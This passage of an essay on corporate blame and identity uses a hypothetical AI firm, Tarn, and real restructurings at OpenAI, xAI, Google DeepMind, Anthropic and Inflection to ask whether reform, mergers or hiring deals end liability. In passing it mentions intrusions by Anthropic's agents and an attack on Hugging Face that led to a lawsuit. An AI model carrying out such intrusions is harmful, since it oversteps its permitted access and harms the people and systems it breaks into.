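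He supports this with an experiment in which participants read about a school in Nazi Germany. They were more likely to say that it had become a different school if it replaced Nazi ideology with ordinary subjects than if it only changed its administrators. But the experiment was about a school rather than a company, and Diamantis (2022), in *Corporate Identity*, also notes rival research suggesting that people judge whether organizations persist mainly by whether their purpose continues. On that view, Tarn would remain the same company as long as it built AI models for profit, whatever it did about safety.

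Diamantis answers several objections. He accepts that some crimes would go unpunished, but says this already happens when a criminal dies, and punishing someone else would not help. Reform would free a company but not a human offender, which he thinks is fair because companies can change more thoroughly than people. He admits that companies would have less incentive to avoid crime, but argues that they would have more incentive to uncover it, so the employees responsible would be more likely to face consequences.

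A harder objection is that if reform made Tarn a different company, the reformed Tarn could no more apologise for the deaths than a stranger could. It also could not take credit for changing, because the company that needed to change would be gone. Diamantis can reply that his claim about identity applies only to criminal punishment, and that Tarn may be the same company for other purposes, such as keeping its contracts. This reply works, but it turns his proposal into a rule about when to stop punishing, which does not show that the reformed company did no wrong.

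### What reform and new staff leave behind

If Tarn replaces everyone who works there but the new staff keep the old rules, the company should still be blamed, because its next committee would release the next dangerous model for the same reasons. The chief executive who voted for the release also remains partly to blame, even if he now works for a rival.

Reform matters more. If blame is a protest, as Piovarchy holds, there is much less to protest about once Tarn admits that the danger was unacceptable and changes how it decides on releases. People would also have less reason to distrust it. If its staff and leaders have changed as well, a fine would fall mostly on people who had no part in the release. Blame should therefore fade, and punishment may lose its point. But Tarn is still the company that released the model, so it can't tell the families that another company did it.

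Tarn's duty to repair the harm remains after it reforms, because becoming safer does not reduce what the families lost. Even a company that was never at fault can inherit this duty. When Corrie merged with Tarn, it took over valuable models and contracts, some of them built with money Tarn had saved by neglecting safety. Corrie could have investigated Tarn before the merger and paid less.

### Shedding blame by design

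Companies sometimes restructure to escape liability. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen faced prosecution for shredding documents about the energy company Enron, it reportedly asked the government to let it split off its Houston office, so that prosecutors could charge only that office. The government refused. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved thousands of claims about its talcum powder into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy within days. Courts rejected that attempt and two later ones.

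Diamantis's rule could also encourage companies to profit from misconduct and then reform to avoid punishment. Suppose that skipping safety tests earns Tarn $300 million and causes $100 million of harm. If Tarn reforms before anyone investigates, it compensates its victims, pays no fine and keeps $200 million. Diamantis replies that a company could do this only once, since genuine reform would remove whatever led it to try, and a company whose executives still think this way has not reformed. That is reassuring about most frauds, but less so about frontier AI, where a single reckless release might cause a catastrophe. Courts could improve the rule by making companies give up their gains as well as pay for the harm.

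A plan to escape blame by restructuring is also a decision of the old company, and making that plan before the wrong makes the wrong worse. The people who drew it up are still to blame for it wherever they go. But if a merger ends Tarn as an agent, its owners lose very little, because they receive shares in Corrie. Restructuring can, however, remove the money to pay victims, so the law should protect the company's debt to its victims most closely.

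### OpenAI's recapitalisation

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. It had first proposed ending its founding nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, who acts for the beneficiaries of the state's charities (in this case, all of humanity), secured a different arrangement, which the Delaware Department of Justice describes in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

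The Foundation is still the legal entity that OpenAI's founders set up in 2015, and OpenAI restructured through its own procedures. OpenAI therefore remains to blame for anything it did wrong before the restructuring, and it still owes its debts.

Only some of OpenAI's earlier promises survived its restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a group of critics, compares the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome. In its Charter, OpenAI had promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The first proposal did not mention this promise, but it survived because the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to follow the Charter. The critics think the promise would have to be in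 the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding. OpenAI's promises that the nonprofit would govern AGI and receive profits above a cap did not survive.

According to Gioino (2026), OpenAI also removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. Its Charter still commits it to long-term safety, so it has not withdrawn that promise, but the mission statement is what most people will read. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, under which it expects to work with governments to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further" (Euronews, 2026).

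Some of the surviving promises may now be easier to enforce. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to the attorneys general at least quarterly, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights. But the arrangement is weakened because the Foundation and the company have almost the same directors. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The critical review *OpenAI Report Card* found that, a year later, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors were not on the company's board. One of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. For the Foundation to overrule the company, the other nine would have to reverse a decision they had made as company directors.

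California has since sued both bodies over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that they endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The attack came after the restructuring, so the state does not need to show that liability passed from an old company to a new one. But if the two bodies argue they are separate agents, the court may have to decide whether the Foundation shares fault for tests the company ran and the Foundation had the power to oversee.

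### xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

xAI merged with X, Elon Musk's social network, in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. A month before the first merger, xAI had published a draft safety framework and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The merged company missed that deadline and published the framework in August. Musk controlled the companies throughout, so nobody can blame the delay on new owners who had never made the promise. The purchase by SpaceX raises a further question, because SpaceX can now overrule xAI. A merger statute passes on legal obligations, but a voluntary framework is not one, so the public can rely on xAI's framework only if SpaceX also stands by it. By contrast, the US Federal Trade Commission worded its 2022 order on Twitter's handling of personal data to bind the company's successors, which include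 X.

Google merged its Google Brain team with DeepMind in April 2023 and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. DeepMind's founders had reportedly made it a condition of selling to Google in 2014 that nobody would use their technology for military purposes, and in 2018 Google publicly promised not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped that promise in February 2025, almost two years after the merger. Hassabis, still in charge, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition and the need for democracies to lead in AI. Continuity of leadership is therefore a poor guarantee that a company will keep its promises.

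Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 changed less than any of these deals. Anthropic is still responsible for its agents' intrusions earlier that year, because it has new shareholders but the same legal entity, staff and models. Anyone who has bought shares since then owns part of a company that must meet whatever obligations those intrusions created. Anthropic cannot say that public shareholders forced it to drop its commitment to pause training, because it did so nine months before the flotation. The flotation may matter more for the promises that remain. Shareholders can change the Long-Term Benefit Trust by a large enough majority, so whether the Trust is safe from change now depends on how many votes the new investors have and what they want.

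### Hiring the team and leaving the company

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders of Inflection, an AI start-up, and most of its roughly 70 staff. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. That August Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, under a similar deal. In such deals the legal entity stays behind, while the people and much of the know-how go to the buyer.

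This kind of deal fits awkwardly into the law of asset sales. The start-up stays in business and its investors do not become shareholders in the buyer, so the deal lacks two of the usual signs of a de facto merger, and liabilities normally stay with the start-up. Britain's competition authority nevertheless decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger under competition law, because Microsoft had acquired Inflection's team and know-how, but it then cleared the deal.

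Suppose Tarn owes its victims $100 million when a rival pays it $650 million to hire its researchers. If Tarn passes most of that money to its investors and keeps $20 million, the victims get 20 cents for each dollar they are owed. Courts can sometimes recover payments that leave a company unable to meet its debts, but requiring Tarn to set aside the $100 million before it pays its investors would be better. The rival would owe the victims nothing merely for hiring the researchers, but it would owe a share if it had helped build the product or had designed the deal to leave them unpaid. Families who sued Character.AI over harm to their children also sued Google, alleging that it had helped develop the technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed one mother's claims against both companies to proceed, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle several of the cases.

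A safety promise can also bind a company that no longer has the staff to keep it. In May 2024, two months after most of its staff had gone to Microsoft, Inflection was one of 16 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Microsoft made the same promise, so Inflection's former researchers still worked for a company bound by it. If they had joined a company that had promised nothing, Inflection would have been bound by its promise while the people who knew how to build the models worked for a company that was not.
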